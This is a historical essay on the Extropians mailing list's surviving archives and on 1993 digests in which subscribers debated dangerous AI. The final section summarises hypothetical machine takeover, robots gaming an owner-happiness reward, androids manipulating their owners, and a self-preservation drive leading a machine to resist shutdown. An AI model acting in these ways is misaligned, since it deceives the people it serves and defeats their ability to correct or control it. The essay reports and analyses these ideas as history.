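# The surviving archives of the Extropians mailing list as a source for the history of AI risk

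## What the list was and which of its years can be read

The Extropians mailing list was an email forum that began in 1991 and belonged to the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation that wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of human life. Its subscribers argued about life extension, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), free markets, cryptography and machines that might one day out-think people. Some of them later shaped the debate about whether such machines could cause disaster, and histories of that debate often go back to the list. In *a double feature on the extropians*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) credits the group with a large influence on today's online intellectual culture, especially effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

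Claims of this kind are hard to check because the public can read only part of what the subscribers wrote. For the first five years, subscribers could not pass on one another's posts without permission, and only fragments from that period are public. Messages from July 1996 onward are on the web.

### The Institute and its people

The list grew out of a magazine, *Extropy*. Max More, a philosopher, and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, published 50 copies of its first issue in 1988. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) wrote in *The Extropian Creed* that the magazine had started the social network from which the email list came. Bell coined the word "extropy", which means roughly the opposite of entropy. He and More formed the Extropy Institute in 1990, according to *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future*, the message in which its president, Natasha Vita-More (2006), told members that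 the board had voted to close it.

Later accounts sometimes get these dates wrong. Giulio Prisco, in Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, puts the founding of the Institute in the 1980s, probably because the magazine is that old. More was vague about when the list began. The Institute's leaflet, which More (1997) posted as *Extropy Institute information*, gives 1991, but two years later More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, wrote "1991 or 1992". The safer date is 1991, which the Institute's official history also gave. More (2001), in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*, pointed a reader to the 1991 entry in that history and confirmed that "Perry" had started the list. He almost certainly meant Perry Metzger, a security specialist and an uncompromising libertarian. So the Institute ran the list, but one of its early enthusiasts seems to have set it up.

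When the list moved to a new server in July 1996, More reposted the Institute's creed, because many newer subscribers might never have read it. *The Extropian Principles* (More 1996) has five headings: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, the last meaning a preference for markets over central planning. More listed artificial intelligence, genetic engineering and migration into space among the technologies that would speed a change for the better. He wrote little about danger, and though he favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", he also wrote that profound innovation "excites rather than frightens us" and had no patience with gloom. Anyone who raised an alarm about thinking machines on this list was arguing, to some degree, against the Institute's creed.

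Besides More, six people matter most to the history of AI on the list:

- Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, wrote about betting markets in ideas and about uploaded minds; The Observer's *The Tommorow People* (1995) ranked him chief among the movement's thinkers.
- Hal Finney helped to develop the encryption program PGP and was the first person to receive a Bitcoin transaction.
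- Wei Dai proposed an early form of electronic money, and a copy of the list's archive bears his name.
- Hans Moravec was a roboticist whose book *Mind Children* stood near the top of the Institute's reading list.
- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, helped to found the World Transhumanist Association and by 2003 held a research fellowship at Oxford.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to build a "seed AI", a program of moderate intelligence that could rewrite its own code and so make itself smarter and smarter.

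Yudkowsky was a subscriber by November 1996, when he wrote *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (Yudkowsky, 1996) to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. He explained that several subscribers had talked of introducing this person to the group, but none had got round to it.

### Messages, digests and archives

To join the list, a person sent an email with "subscribe extropians" and an address in the body, and a program called Majordomo added the address. Every post and reply then went to all subscribers. Writers usually copied the lines they were answering and typed their response underneath, so one message often preserves parts of others. Tim Freeman's *History/archive of list (was Re: is there an archive ...)* quotes a notice of 25 July 1996 in which David McFadzean, the list's administrator, gave the address of the new web archive. The quotation preserves McFadzean's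 sentence even if the original message is lost.

A digest is one long email that bundles many list messages. It spared subscribers many separate emails. The index page for August 2000, headed *Extropians*, lists 1,633 messages, or more than fifty a day. Digests matter to historians because one saved file can preserve what a dozen people wrote, including people who kept nothing themselves.

The list's web archive put copies of its messages on a website, where people who had never subscribed could read them. It used a program called Hypermail, which turns each message into a web page and sorts the pages by date, author, subject and thread (a message together with its replies). Copies of an archive on other servers are called mirrors. The archive also changed the terms on which people wrote. The list rules of October 1996, sent under the subject line *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, included a notice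 that others might forward subscribers' posts and that a public archive would hold them.

### Which years are readable

| Period | Readable? | Where | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 to mid-1996 | Only fragments | The diyhpl.us server; archives of other lists | Digests from 1993; forwarded messages |
| July 1996 to at least April 2003 | Yes | First lucifer.com; now Wei Dai's mirror, diyhpl.us and GitHub | Hypermail pages; raw data |
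| The break, up to October 2003 | No known public copy | None known | None known |
| October 2003 onwards (extropy-chat) | Yes | lists.extropy.org | Web archive |

The public archive began in July 1996. On 25 July, in his message with the creed, More wrote that posts were "now appearing on the archive". Nine days later, More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, told a subscriber who wanted the whole run that there was no archive for the first five years and that the current one was a couple of weeks old. He must have meant no public archive, because later that month, in *Extropians list archives (was transhuman sex)*, he mentioned that he had almost all of the old messages himself. Few of them are public. Some material survives because people sent it elsewhere. For example, James Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, forwarded the list's statistics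 to Cypherpunks, a cryptography list with its own public archive.

It is less clear when the old list ended. Wei Dai's mirror holds a conference programme that James Hughes (2003) posted as *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale* on 11 April 2003, so the list was still active then. The page's footer shows that Hypermail generated it on 12 April, and the list may have continued for some time after that. The archive of the successor list, extropy-chat, starts in October 2003, as Prisco notes, so the gap between the lists was six months at most.

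The archives' dates show that the gap between them is shorter than the year and a half or so reported by a commenter on Boyd Kane's *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), which presented a searchable edition of the messages. The commenter, who had posted on both lists, gave a more believable account of the cause, saying that the old list ran into technical trouble and its people rebuilt it on a new platform. He regards extropy-chat as practically the same list, which is a fair view of its membership. For dating messages, it is better to treat the two separately, since a message from the summer of 2003 could be missing from both.

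Kane counted about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors in the old archive, and 256,000 messages in the old archive and its successor combined. He says the old archive covers about eight years, but July 1996 to April 2003 is just under seven.

The old archive is large but incomplete. Ziana Astralos (2002), in *Re: forum.javien.com ? Be nice we're on record*, described several archives running side by side, each of which occasionally missed a few messages. In *META: Extropians list to become two lists*, More (May 1998) announced that the existing list would stay open to everyone, including hostile outsiders, while a new one, Extropians-Select, would let Institute members discuss ideas in depth without having to defend the basics. If a significant number of members used Select, some of the more serious discussion after 1998 took place outside the public archive.

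### First made, first surviving, first found

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, including human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. This is a narrower subject than superhuman machines, which the Extropians discussed often and mostly with enthusiasm. Moravec is hard to classify. In a 1993 exchange with the writer Mark Dery, which Goertzel quotes, he predicted that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket", and he did not seem troubled by this. His forecast fits the definition because humanity loses its place to robots. But Moravec was not warning anybody, and a history that lists him among the early voices of alarm would misrepresent him. It seems best to record a prediction like his separately from a claim that the outcome would be bad and that someone ought to prevent it.

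Searching the archive for "Singularity" is also a poor way to find discussion of AI, because the word had two meanings there. In the creed that More posted in 1996, the Singularity is a time when change becomes so fast and radical that nobody can foresee life beyond it, which does not have to involve machines. In Goertzel's sketch of Yudkowsky four years later, it is the point at which artificial intelligence first exceeds human intelligence.

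Prisco believes that many important ideas "originated on the Extropy list or at least found an early greenhouse there". Evidence that the list fostered an idea early on is easily mistaken for evidence that the idea originated there. Even when the earliest readable statement of an idea is on the list, the idea may have begun elsewhere.

The answer depends on distinguishing three dates for an idea. The first is when someone first stated it, anywhere. The second is the date of the earliest surviving statement, which may be much later. The third is the date of the earliest statement anyone has found so far. Suppose that a subscriber warned of runaway AI in a private post of 1992, now lost, that the web archive holds a similar warning from 1997, and that historians know only of one from 1999. The three dates are then 1992, 1997 and 1999. A researcher who finds the 1997 post has found an antedating,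 meaning an example earlier than any previously known. This changes the third date to 1997 and leaves the other two unchanged.

It is easy to mistake the start of the surviving archives for the start of the list, and one of the list's best-known members did so. In June 1999 Yudkowsky (1999), who had been reading the list for more than two years, admitted in *Re: Nextropians* that he had somehow picked up the impression that it was launched in 1996. Harvey Newstrom, another subscriber, had already guessed why: "You must think the list archives cover the whole list."

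The same error is harder to notice when it concerns an idea. A dated message proves that the idea existed by that day, but not that it was new, since its author may have met it in a book, at a conference or in a private email. The absence of an idea from earlier messages is stronger evidence that it was new when more of the earlier discussion is readable. An idea that first appears in 2001, after almost five years of public messages without it, may well have been new to the list. If an idea first appears in August 1996, there are only a few weeks of earlier public messages to check. Ideas that subscribers had already been discussing would tend to first appear publicly in those opening months, and would look as if they had begun then.

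## The private years: what members said was kept and lost

A list rule keeps most of what subscribers wrote before July 1996 out of reach. In the administrative notes of Extropy Institute's *Extropians Digest V93 #0394* (16 July 1993), the list administrator, Harry Shapiro, reminded readers that "this list is private; messages must not be forwarded without their author's permission." Three months earlier, Shapiro (1993) was already signing his email as administrator of a "Private Communication for the Extropian Community since 1991". Most of the other testimony about the rule comes from members recalling it in August 1996 or later, and some of them remembered it as stricter than Shapiro's wording.

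The rule let people do what they liked with their own posts. In November 1992 Tim May, who had started the Cypherpunks list with Eric Hughes, described it in a message to the Extropians. He then forwarded the message to Cypherpunks, and *The Cypherpunks List* (May, 1992) is still in that list's archive. Posts that survive in this way are not a fair sample of the private years, because they lean towards cryptography and come from people who wrote to several lists.

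May (1994) recalled in *Re: Cyberspace, Crypto Anarchy, and Pushing Limits* that he, Hal Finney and others had argued on the Extropians list over whether the Institute owned it. May thought it silly for subscribers to claim a say in running the list just because they had taken part in it. But under Shapiro's wording, even the list's owner could not republish a post without asking its author, which would complicate any plan to publish the old messages.

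### Why the list was private

On 2 August 1996, in response to Eugene Leitl's question about a web archive of the old list, Freeman explained what he knew of the rule's purpose. He saw two advantages in it. People could speak with some confidence that their words would not reach their employers. Some subscribers also thought that sending copyrighted material to a private list did not count as publishing it, a view Freeman found dubious.

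Freeman did not believe that either advantage explained the rule. He had once asked about it, and someone who knew the history refused to tell him but mentioned AMIX, the American Information Exchange, an online market for information that had closed by 1996. From this he guessed that the list had originally been open and that someone had tried to sell its archives on AMIX.

More replied the next day and disagreed with most of this. He was puzzled by the talk of a refusal, since nothing about the policy was secret. He did not remember any attempt to sell the archives, and he did not think there had ever been a time when the list was not private. He confirmed that the worry about employers had been "one consideration". But he agreed with Freeman that an anonymous remailer, which strips the sender's name from an email, protected people better than trusting every subscriber to keep quiet, and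 he gave this as one reason for the change of policy. Copyright had not been a reason for him, and he could not recall it being one for anyone else involved in the decision. He thought the copyright concern sounded like Perry Metzger, whom he named as the person who started the list and "very soon turned it over".

More was president of the Institute and well placed to know. Shapiro's 1993 signature also supports his claim that the list had been private from the start. More's answer on copyright is weaker, because Metzger ran the list first and may have had his own reasons. In the July 1993 digest, Metzger's posts have the header "redistribute only with permission", but Robin Hanson's and Nick Szabo's do not. Evidently Metzger cared about who copied his words, whether or not copyright was the reason.

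The mention of AMIX probably has a more ordinary explanation than Freeman's. More allowed that individuals might have hoped to sell their own restricted writings there, and people were certainly discussing the idea of charging for posts. May (1993), in *Options for Speech on Cypherpunks*, asked how he could limit redistribution if he tried to sell his posts. He also thought somebody could make a business of selling subscriptions to the Cypherpunks and Extropians lists, like magazines, for perhaps $20 a year. A writer with such plans would have wanted a rule against forwarding. This explanation is also a guess, but unlike Freeman's it does not depend on an earlier, open list that More could not remember.

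*Re: PR disasters* (2000), a message sent four years later, on 24 June, gives the fullest account of the candour argument. The surviving copy lacks its author's name. The writer thought the early policy was mostly about public relations, because people would censor themselves if they feared their words might harm them later. This fits the worry about employers that More had confirmed. But subscribers in June 2000 were discussing how outsiders might use archived posts against them, and the writer also proposed a new, more freewheeling list with a no-archive rule. That proposal gave the writer a reason to remember the old rule as a defence of free discussion.

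### The rescue plan of August 1996

On 3 August, half an hour before he answered Freeman, More made the first suggestion for saving the old posts. He proposed that members add their most significant old messages to the new web archive, provided they had the consent of anyone they quoted, but he suspected that this would be too much hassle for most people.

Finney (1996), in *Re: The Extropian Principles*, wrote on 7 August that he had joined in August 1991 and had been reading some of the "very old posts" that day. He had found an early version of the Institute's principles that had "Cooperative Diversity" in place of intelligent technology and spontaneous order. He said he might repost some of the old messages the next day, so his posts from the following days are worth checking for material from the private years. His remark about the principles also suggests that a historian could use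 the old posts to trace how the principles changed from draft to draft.

On 8 August Hanson (1996), in *Old Extropians Archives*, proposed something more systematic:

1. One volunteer would act as the central contact.
2. Everyone else would email that person their private archives, along with permission to make their own messages available.
3. A program would then go through the combined collection and delete every post, and every quotation, by anyone who had not given permission.

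Hanson argued that doing it this way had economies of scale. He had "many megs" of old messages and did not think people wanted him to post them all to the list.

The plan treated silence as a refusal, which followed the old rule but would have removed a lot of text. Whole posts are easy to delete because the sender's address is at the top, but quotations are harder. In the July 1993 digest, some writers marked quoted lines with an angle bracket and others with a vertical bar and a bracket, and they named the person they were quoting in various ways or not at all. A program would have missed some quotations and credited others to the wrong person, so somebody would have had to check its work.

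Max More strongly supported the proposal on 11 August, but he wanted more of the work done by hand. One person would be coordinator and main archivist, while others would track down past contributors' current addresses and ask for their permission. If a really good post quoted someone they couldn't find, they could cut the quotation, even if this left the message "slightly puzzling". He said he had almost all the posts from the list's five years, mostly on floppy disks, and would soon put them on a Zip disk, a removable disk with far more room.

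Then the plan seems to have stalled. On 23 August Leitl complained that the list's policy kept members from the old archives, which he knew contained excellent technical material. More, who had quoted Hanson's proposal in full and endorsed it twelve days earlier, answered that there had been some talk of collecting the posts and asked who had suggested or volunteered for it. He again offered his own archives to anyone willing to go through them for good posts and write to the authors.

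Nobody appears to have taken up the offer. Freeman had predicted this at the start of the month, when he wrote that a public archive would mean either getting permission from a great many people or being blamed by them. Some of the people whose permission mattered most had also left the list. *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, a message May posted in January 1996, mentions that he and Metzger had both left by early 1994. If Metzger, the list's founder, had refused or had not replied, Hanson's program would have removed his posts and everyone's quotations from them.

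### Conflicting statements, 1996 to 2006

The question came up again in June 1999, when Newstrom corrected Yudkowsky about the list's age. Newstrom's remarks survive as quotations in Yudkowsky's reply. Finney's later judgment of the archives is also second-hand. Giulio Prisco quoted it in a 2014 CryptoCoinsNews article on the Extropian roots of Bitcoin. Prisco placed it directly after another remark by Finney, which he dated to 2006, so both are probably from that year.

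| Date | Who | Statement | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August 1996 | More | "There is no archive for the first five years of the list" | A public web archive, which is what Leitl had asked about |
| 11 August 1996 | More | He has almost all the posts | His private copy |
| 16 June 1999 | Newstrom, quoted by Yudkowsky | "The early days were not archived, and the archives are not published" | Both kinds of archive, inconsistently |
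| 16 June 1999 | Yudkowsky | Has nobody kept five years of posts? | A reaction to Newstrom, with no knowledge of his own |
| 16 June 1999 | More | He has practically all of it, and believes at least a couple of others do | His private copy; a belief about other people's |
| 24 June 2000 | *Re: PR disasters* | No publishable record exists; individuals probably kept partial archives | A published record; a guess about private copies |
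| Probably 2006 | Finney, quoted by CryptoCoinsNews | "Quasi-secrecy" about archives meant that much of the discussion "has been lost" | Unclear |

More's statements are consistent, since by "no archive" he meant no public archive. But a historian who quotes only the first statement would conclude that the messages were lost.

Newstrom is the only source for the claim that nobody archived the early list. He contradicted himself in one sentence by saying both that the list had no archives and that its archives were unpublished, though he may only have meant that there was no official archive. Yudkowsky compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria, but he was repeating what Newstrom had just told him. Later that day, More told Yudkowsky to relax.

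The message of June 2000 is harder to attribute. Finney may have written it, since he worked on cryptography and the message describes a way to hide subscribers' identities by running each email address through a secret mathematical function, giving each subscriber a stable pseudonym. But the writer says "I would guess" that individuals had kept partial archives in violation of the agreement, and Finney had told the whole list about his own archive four years earlier. Perhaps he had lost his files or was being discreet, or perhaps somebody else wrote the message. Until a copy that names the author turns up, it is safer to cite the message as anonymous.

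The rule also became stricter in later recollections. In 1993 Shapiro asked subscribers not to forward messages without permission. In 1999 Newstrom recalled that they "weren't allowed to copy list postings to anyone else", and the message of 2000 describes an agreement not to store other people's messages without their permission. The list may have had a stricter rule in 1991 and relaxed it before 1993. If so, it is odd that More, Hanson and Finney all mentioned their archives so casually in August 1996.

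The list's own software also kept messages. Ray Cromwell (1994), in *mailing list software*, described the program he had written for the list under contract to the Institute. It stored recent messages for subscribers to search and resent old ones on request. Since the Institute paid for this program, it is unlikely to have banned storing posts outright.

Newstrom's memory of a paid, members-only list is better supported. Greg Burch, writing as a director of the Institute in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* (1998), said the list had been private "for a significant period", open only to members and other paying subscribers. There may not have been a fee from the beginning. In July 1993 the Free Software Foundation was providing the hardware, but by January 1994, according to Cromwell, the list ran on a commercial service that charged for it. Burch dated the move to a new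 server and the end of the fee to "a little over three years" before August 1998, which would be the middle of 1995. But More announced the move in July 1996, as it was happening, and his message is better evidence than Burch's memory.

### What became of the copies

At least three people said in August 1996 that they had old messages. Hanson said he had many megabytes, More said he had nearly everything, and Finney said he had files, which seem to have gone back to the list's first months. In 1999 More wrote of "at least a couple of others", and he may have meant Hanson and Finney.

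The server is unlikely to have preserved much. Cromwell allowed one megabyte for the message store and put the traffic at about 50 messages a day. The July 1993 digest has 23 messages in about 70,000 bytes, or roughly three kilobytes each, so a megabyte would hold about a week of the list. The store could be made larger, but it was probably meant to help subscribers catch up on messages they had missed rather than to archive the list.

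The same arithmetic makes More's claim believable. A year at that rate comes to about 55 megabytes, or some 40 floppies. The whole run would have fitted on a few Zip disks, which held 100 megabytes each at the time.

There is little later information about these copies. The diyhpl.us server has an *Extropians Digest* (1993) from 1 August that the list sent to More's university address, in a folder whose name looks like a disk label. This fits More's account of the floppies but does not prove that the digest came from them. When Prisco republished his article in Turing Church, he added a guide to what people could still read. He had collected scans of all 17 issues of *Extropy*, but the earliest list archive he mentioned began in 1996. Finney died in 2014. More and Hanson are the obvious people to ask about the copies, though the disks may no longer be readable.

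The missing messages are probably spread unevenly over the five years. May recalled that for most of 1993 the Extropians list had been busier than Cypherpunks, so busy that its managers tried ratings and quotas for posters. He had also heard that by January 1996, two years after he left, the list carried less than one message a day. If this secondhand figure is roughly right, most of the lost text dates from before 1995. A full set of messages from 1993 alone would fill a large part of the gap.

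Members disagreed about how good the lost discussions were. Finney, in the passage that Prisco quoted, called them "among the most dynamic and engaging we have ever encountered". Tom Bell (1999), in *Re: Nextropians: Where R They Now?*, warned against mourning a golden age. He wrote that the list of the early 1990s had plenty of argumentative and poorly informed subscribers, and that the Institute expelled at least one, who apparently came back under various pseudonyms. Bell was defending the list of 1999 against complaints, so he had a reason to play down the old one, but the quarrels he described did happen, and May also remembered the noise.

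The old posts may still be more candid than the later ones. Subscribers in 1993 were assured that nobody would pass their words on without asking. If the assurance worked as intended, they may have said things about dangerous technologies, or about each other, that they would not have put in a public archive. Finney (2004), in *Writing for the Future*, told subscribers to the successor list that public and private archives would preserve their words, and that more people might read them in the far future than in the present.

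## Digests from 1993 and what they say about dangerous AI

The largest known surviving material from the list's private years is a group of plain-text digests from the summer of 1993. They are stored on the diyhpl.us server, in numbered disk folders under a directory named "raided-mailing-list-archives". Searching turns up six of them, sent between 16 July and 9 August, in the folders for disks 16 to 18. In them, subscribers argued about whether intelligent machines would obey their owners, how fast the machines might take over, and whether a takeover would matter.

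### The files and where they came from

The digests are emails to Max More, so these copies come from a subscriber's mailbox and not from the list's own server. The headers that name a recipient all give more@usc.edu, his address at the University of Southern California. The copies may be from the floppies that More mentioned in 1996.

The files look genuine. Posts in one digest quote posts in another, and details in one digest match a message preserved independently. In *CFP93 information (fwd)*, Moulton (1992) told the Extropians about a conference on computers, freedom and privacy, and somebody forwarded the notice to the Cypherpunks list with its headers intact. The digest that Extropy Institute sent on 16 July 1993 has the same Extropians list address and includes a post by Moulton from the same account.

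| Digest | Size in bytes | What it has on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | 70,026 | Hanson's question about big problems; the first replies |
| 26 July | 52,354 | Hanson's review of a chapter by Moravec |
| 27 July (one part) | 52,760 | Moravec's reply and his next chapter; Witham on timing |
| 27 July (another part) | 57,660 | McCluskey on hostile or indifferent AI |
| 1 August | 51,408 | Swank on obedience and manipulation; a debate about machine minds |
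| 9 August | 51,293 | A mistaken sighting of an AI on a discussion forum |

Together these digests total about 335,000 bytes, roughly two days of the list at its 1993 volume. There are probably more. Titles such as "DIG727 4" seem to combine a date with a part number. That file would then be the fourth part of the mail for 27 July, and only one other part from that day has turned up. A mail program also numbered the items. The digest of 1 August is message 33 and the one of 9 August is message 73, so if both came from the same mailbox, about forty items arrived in between.

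The set may once have gone back to the spring of 1993, judging by the disk numbers. At 150,000 to 250,000 bytes a day, a floppy would have held six to nine days of list mail, and the numbering implies fifteen earlier disks. This is only a guess, and it assumes that all fifteen were full of list mail. No digest from any other month or year has come to light. The fragments that survive on other lists, such as Moulton's notice and the statistics that Wilson forwarded in 1994, are about other things.

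It is not known who put the files on the server, when, or with whose permission. The word "raided" may only be a joke about gathering other people's archives, and it proves neither theft nor consent. Max More could have given the files away himself, but the privacy rule let him give permission only for his own posts. The digests contain whole posts by dozens of people, including several that Perry Metzger had marked for redistribution only with permission, so whoever published them apparently did not follow the 1996 plan to remove posts by anyone who had not agreed.

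### "Insolent AI" among twenty problems

On 16 July Robin Hanson asked subscribers what the biggest upcoming problems were. He thought that people who already took nanotechnology, AI and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) seriously had an advantage in working out the consequences. He argued that cautious people should look first at what could go wrong, because a few big losses can outweigh many gains. He considered a problem bigger if the harm was severe, widespread, likely and near, and better suited to the list if few other people took it seriously and somebody needed to act soon. Some twenty years later effective altruists were ranking causes in a similar way, by their scale, how neglected they were and how much anyone could do about them.

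Hanson gave twenty examples. "Insolent AI" came third, after grey goo (tiny machines that copy themselves out of control) and sudden shifts of power caused by breakthroughs in nanotechnology. Nuclear war, cluttered orbits, the torture of copied minds and igniting the sun came further down. He did not explain "insolent", but the word suggests a servant who answers back, which is a smaller worry than a machine that kills everybody. The order looks casual, so third place isn't good evidence of how serious he thought the danger was.

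The replies from that day were mostly about work. Rich Walker, who was in robotics, expected real robots to put about 90% of the workforce out of a job in their first fifteen years, while governments failed to see it coming and owners kept the profits. He thought the long run would be pleasant. Edward O'Connell, a science-fiction writer who called himself barely Extropian, shared the worry about jobs. He also imagined that people would copy their own minds and use the copies as slaves, and that nobody with a body to feed could compete with them.

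O'Connell also teased the list. He wrote that, on the Extropian view, there could be no problems in the end, even if superior AIs replaced everyone, because from the proper perspective it was all evolution. This was a caricature, but Hans Moravec soon posted something quite close to it.

### Moravec's robots and the fate of Earth

*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) described the robots of the near future as "literal-minded slaves". In July, Moravec sent the list a book chapter also titled "The Age of Robots", and the *Extropians Digest* of 26 July contains Hanson's review of it, with long extracts. Moravec imagined an Earth on which fully automated companies did nearly all the work and people lived on the taxes the companies paid. To keep the companies harmless, humans would build into them a much longer version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, perhaps the whole of company law, with human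 rights and weightings for conflicts between rules. Law-abiding companies would have to act together against outlaws, and a company that grew too large would have to split.

Moravec considered unlimited superintelligence "too dangerous for Earth", so people who wanted to become superintelligent would have to give up their legal standing as humans and leave. No such order would exist in space, where the built-in laws would matter less and less as the robot companies altered themselves without direction from human voters.

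Much of this resembles later work on AI safety. Moravec saw that simple rules would conflict, that people would need robots to police robots, and that a machine able to redesign itself might not keep the rules it started with. Later writers treated that last point as one of the hardest problems in the subject, while Moravec simply expected it to happen in space.

Hanson did not believe that technology could be restricted on Earth but left unrestricted in space. He asked why people with the will and the power to restrict it on Earth would not do the same in the rest of the solar system, and what would keep such laws in force on Earth if competition ruled them out in space. Anyone who proposes to restrict dangerous AI in one country while others carry on has to answer much the same objection.

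Moravec more or less conceded in a reply of 26 July, which is in one part of the *Extropians Digest* for 27 July. He wrote that if events took their easiest course, robots would seize control at the first opportunity and biology would be "a dead duck". The arrangement in his chapter would delay this slightly through some deft engineering, he wrote, but only until the next chapter. He posted the start of that next chapter less than half an hour later.

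In it the former humans and former companies, which he called Exes, spread outwards and turn matter into computers. In the end they form a bubble of thought that grows at nearly the speed of light. The robots that defend Earth are helpless when it arrives, because it takes over the very stuff they are made of. Moravec did not describe this as a loss, since he expected the bubble to remember whatever it absorbed, and he did a calculation to show that it would have room:

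- From a limit in physics, the Bekenstein bound, he took it that the matter of one human body could hold 10⁴⁵ bits.
- He estimated a human mind at less than 10¹⁵ bits, and the whole population of the world, with bodies and surroundings, at 10²⁸.
- One body's worth of matter could therefore hold 10¹⁵ individuals, each with 10¹⁵ times the capacity of a human mind, because 10¹⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 10¹⁵ = 10⁴⁵.

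By these figures, a copy of humanity would take up almost none of the space. People might go on living as simulations, unaware that anything had changed, and with a longer future than they had before.

Later extinction scenarios also centre on machines that compete for resources, convert everything they reach and overwhelm every defence. The later writers doubted that such machines would bother to keep a copy. Moravec's numbers show only that keeping one would take few resources. He thought the machines would want to keep one because the past would interest them, as history and as material for stories. But the same chapter describes a constant competition that weeds out ineffective ways of thinking, and an interest in human beings might not survive it.

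### Witham on how little time there would be

Steve Witham, who signed himself FutureNerd, worried about timing. He and Metzger had been discussing whether people could get AIs to serve them by copying the AIs and culling the copies, presumably keeping the obedient ones. Witham called the technique powerful and monstrous. Metzger thought that if it could be done at all, humans or their successors would find a way.

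Witham agreed, but he did not think they would have long enough. In his post of 26 July he considered the interval between the first AI of roughly human ability and AIs dominating the economy. He expected suitable computers to be plentiful before anybody had the software to make them think. He wrote that "it's all over" once a single copy of that software was on a public file server, where anyone could download it.

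Later writers used the term "hardware overhang" for a surplus of computers that could run AI once someone wrote the right program, and like Witham, they argued that this surplus might let AI spread suddenly. Witham's version is simpler than most of theirs because it requires only copying, not a machine that makes itself more intelligent, like the seed AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to build. The danger he described sounds like a leak that results in economic dominance, and he doesn't mention anyone dying.

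The argument depends heavily on whether many people would have computers able to run the AI. If the first human-level AI needed a rare and expensive machine, thousands of people could download the AI but hardly any could run it. Witham said only that the hardware would "probably" be ready, and gave no figures.

### Happy owners and obedient machines

The most detailed exchange grew out of Moravec's suggestion that a robot with a conditioning system like an animal's would need only detectors that rewarded it for doing what its builders wanted and punished it for breaking taboos. Witham answered that the simplest version was a pleasure button in the owner's hand, and that this would not leave the owner in charge. Owner, button and robot slave would become one system. If the slave had most of the system's intelligence, the owner would be a minor component that the slave would presumably learn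 to operate.

Moravec replied that he had meant a program inside the robot. The robot would feel good when its "psychology module" reported that its owner was happy. Witham then asked who would train the module to give the right answers, and how anyone could program it with a subtle enough idea of what the owner wanted. Both questions are still central to AI safety. Researchers now call it "reward hacking" when a system earns its reward without doing what its designers intended. Moravec's module would be as vulnerable to this as Witham's button.

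Peter McCluskey took the doubts further that same night, in a post in the other part of the *Extropians Digest* for 27 July. He could imagine programmers keeping a mind enslaved if they had designed it piece by piece. But he thought the first AIs were more likely to be uploaded people, who would refuse, or neural networks developed partly by simulated evolution. Adding a conditioning system to a neural network would be far harder, and he could not think how anyone would verify that it worked as intended. Such a network would become intelligent because its makers rewarded independent thought, and he did not see how they could fully combine that with rewarding servility.

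McCluskey then returned to Hanson's original question. He worried most that people would build AI that harmed the human race, through hostility or merely "the indifference we show to ants", before he and his friends could upload. This is the clearest warning in the six digests. Moravec, by contrast, took the same kind of outcome calmly. McCluskey also saw that a machine need not hate people to harm them, a point that later writers made repeatedly. Later developments support his doubt about verification too, since neural networks did turn out to be the route to capable AI and it is still hard to check what goals they have learned.

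But he did not suggest that anyone should slow AI down or find a way to make it safe. He hoped that uploading would arrive first, at least for himself and his friends.

Edgar Swank answered all of them on 31 July in a post titled "AI's as dangerous slaves", which appeared in the *Extropians Digest* of 1 August. He agreed with Witham that "owner happiness" was a dangerous goal to give a robot, and preferred to compel it to follow orders. He reasoned that a foolhardy owner might still order the robot to make him happy, but could at least cancel the order before the robot did any irreversible damage.

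Swank admitted that a clever android might manipulate its owner into giving the orders it wanted, and his remedy was for the owner to ask the android about it. In his comic example, the owner tells the android to confess, and it admits that it used sex to distract him from a second dessert and steered him into buying it jewellery. The owner approves of the first trick, and orders the android to get his explicit permission before using any more subtle ploys on him.

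This only works if the android has to tell the truth. An android that follows orders will answer honestly, and its owner may learn about side effects he had missed, but if its obedience has failed, its answers are no more reliable than the rest of its behaviour. Swank noticed this difficulty in the case of uploads. He imagined a poor, dying person who accepts a life of virtual luxury in return for spending a few minutes a day running somebody's android, with deletion as the penalty for failure. An uploaded person, he wrote, would have its own interests, think faster than its owner and be under no compulsion to be truthful, so the risk of manipulation would return.

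He also answered McCluskey, suggesting that neural networks could handle seeing, walking and speech while an ordinary logical program directed them. The networks could communicate with each other only through that program. This would presumably have let people read and control the part that made the decisions. In the systems engineers later built, neural networks also make the decisions.

Swank's wish for orders that the owner can cancel resembles what AI safety researchers now call corrigibility, which means that a machine lets people correct it or switch it off. But he thought of it as a household problem, in which the possible victim was a man who might spend too much on jewellery. He assumed that an android would have no real self-interest beyond a rudimentary drive to preserve itself, which it would need so that its owner didn't have to keep repairing it. Many later writers thought that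 even this drive could lead a machine to resist being switched off.

Owner happiness came up again in July 1999 in the thread *Re: Robots in Social Positions*, where a subscriber proposed a robot with a dog's drive to "make my master happy". Someone replied that trying to control a mind that might be sentient was immoral, an issue Swank had addressed only briefly.

### What three and a half weeks can establish

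By the end of July 1993, subscribers had discussed the risk of telling a robot to keep its owner happy, machines that manipulate the person giving them orders, the difficulty of verifying a neural network's motives, and a takeover too fast for people to manage. Any history that places the Extropians' first encounter with these ideas after that date is wrong. The digests also show some of the links between people. For instance, McCluskey's warning was a response to a question Hanson had asked ten days before.

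The digests are much less useful for judging how common worries about dangerous AI were. The files hold about two days' worth of text out of five years, and searching them for AI tends to turn up the digests that mention it. The limited evidence points both ways. In a post of 24 July that another subscriber quoted, Paul Whitmore complained of a "near-luddite strain of anxiety" in many messages about future competition with robots. There must have been quite a few such messages, but most are missing, and they seem to have been mainly about jobs.

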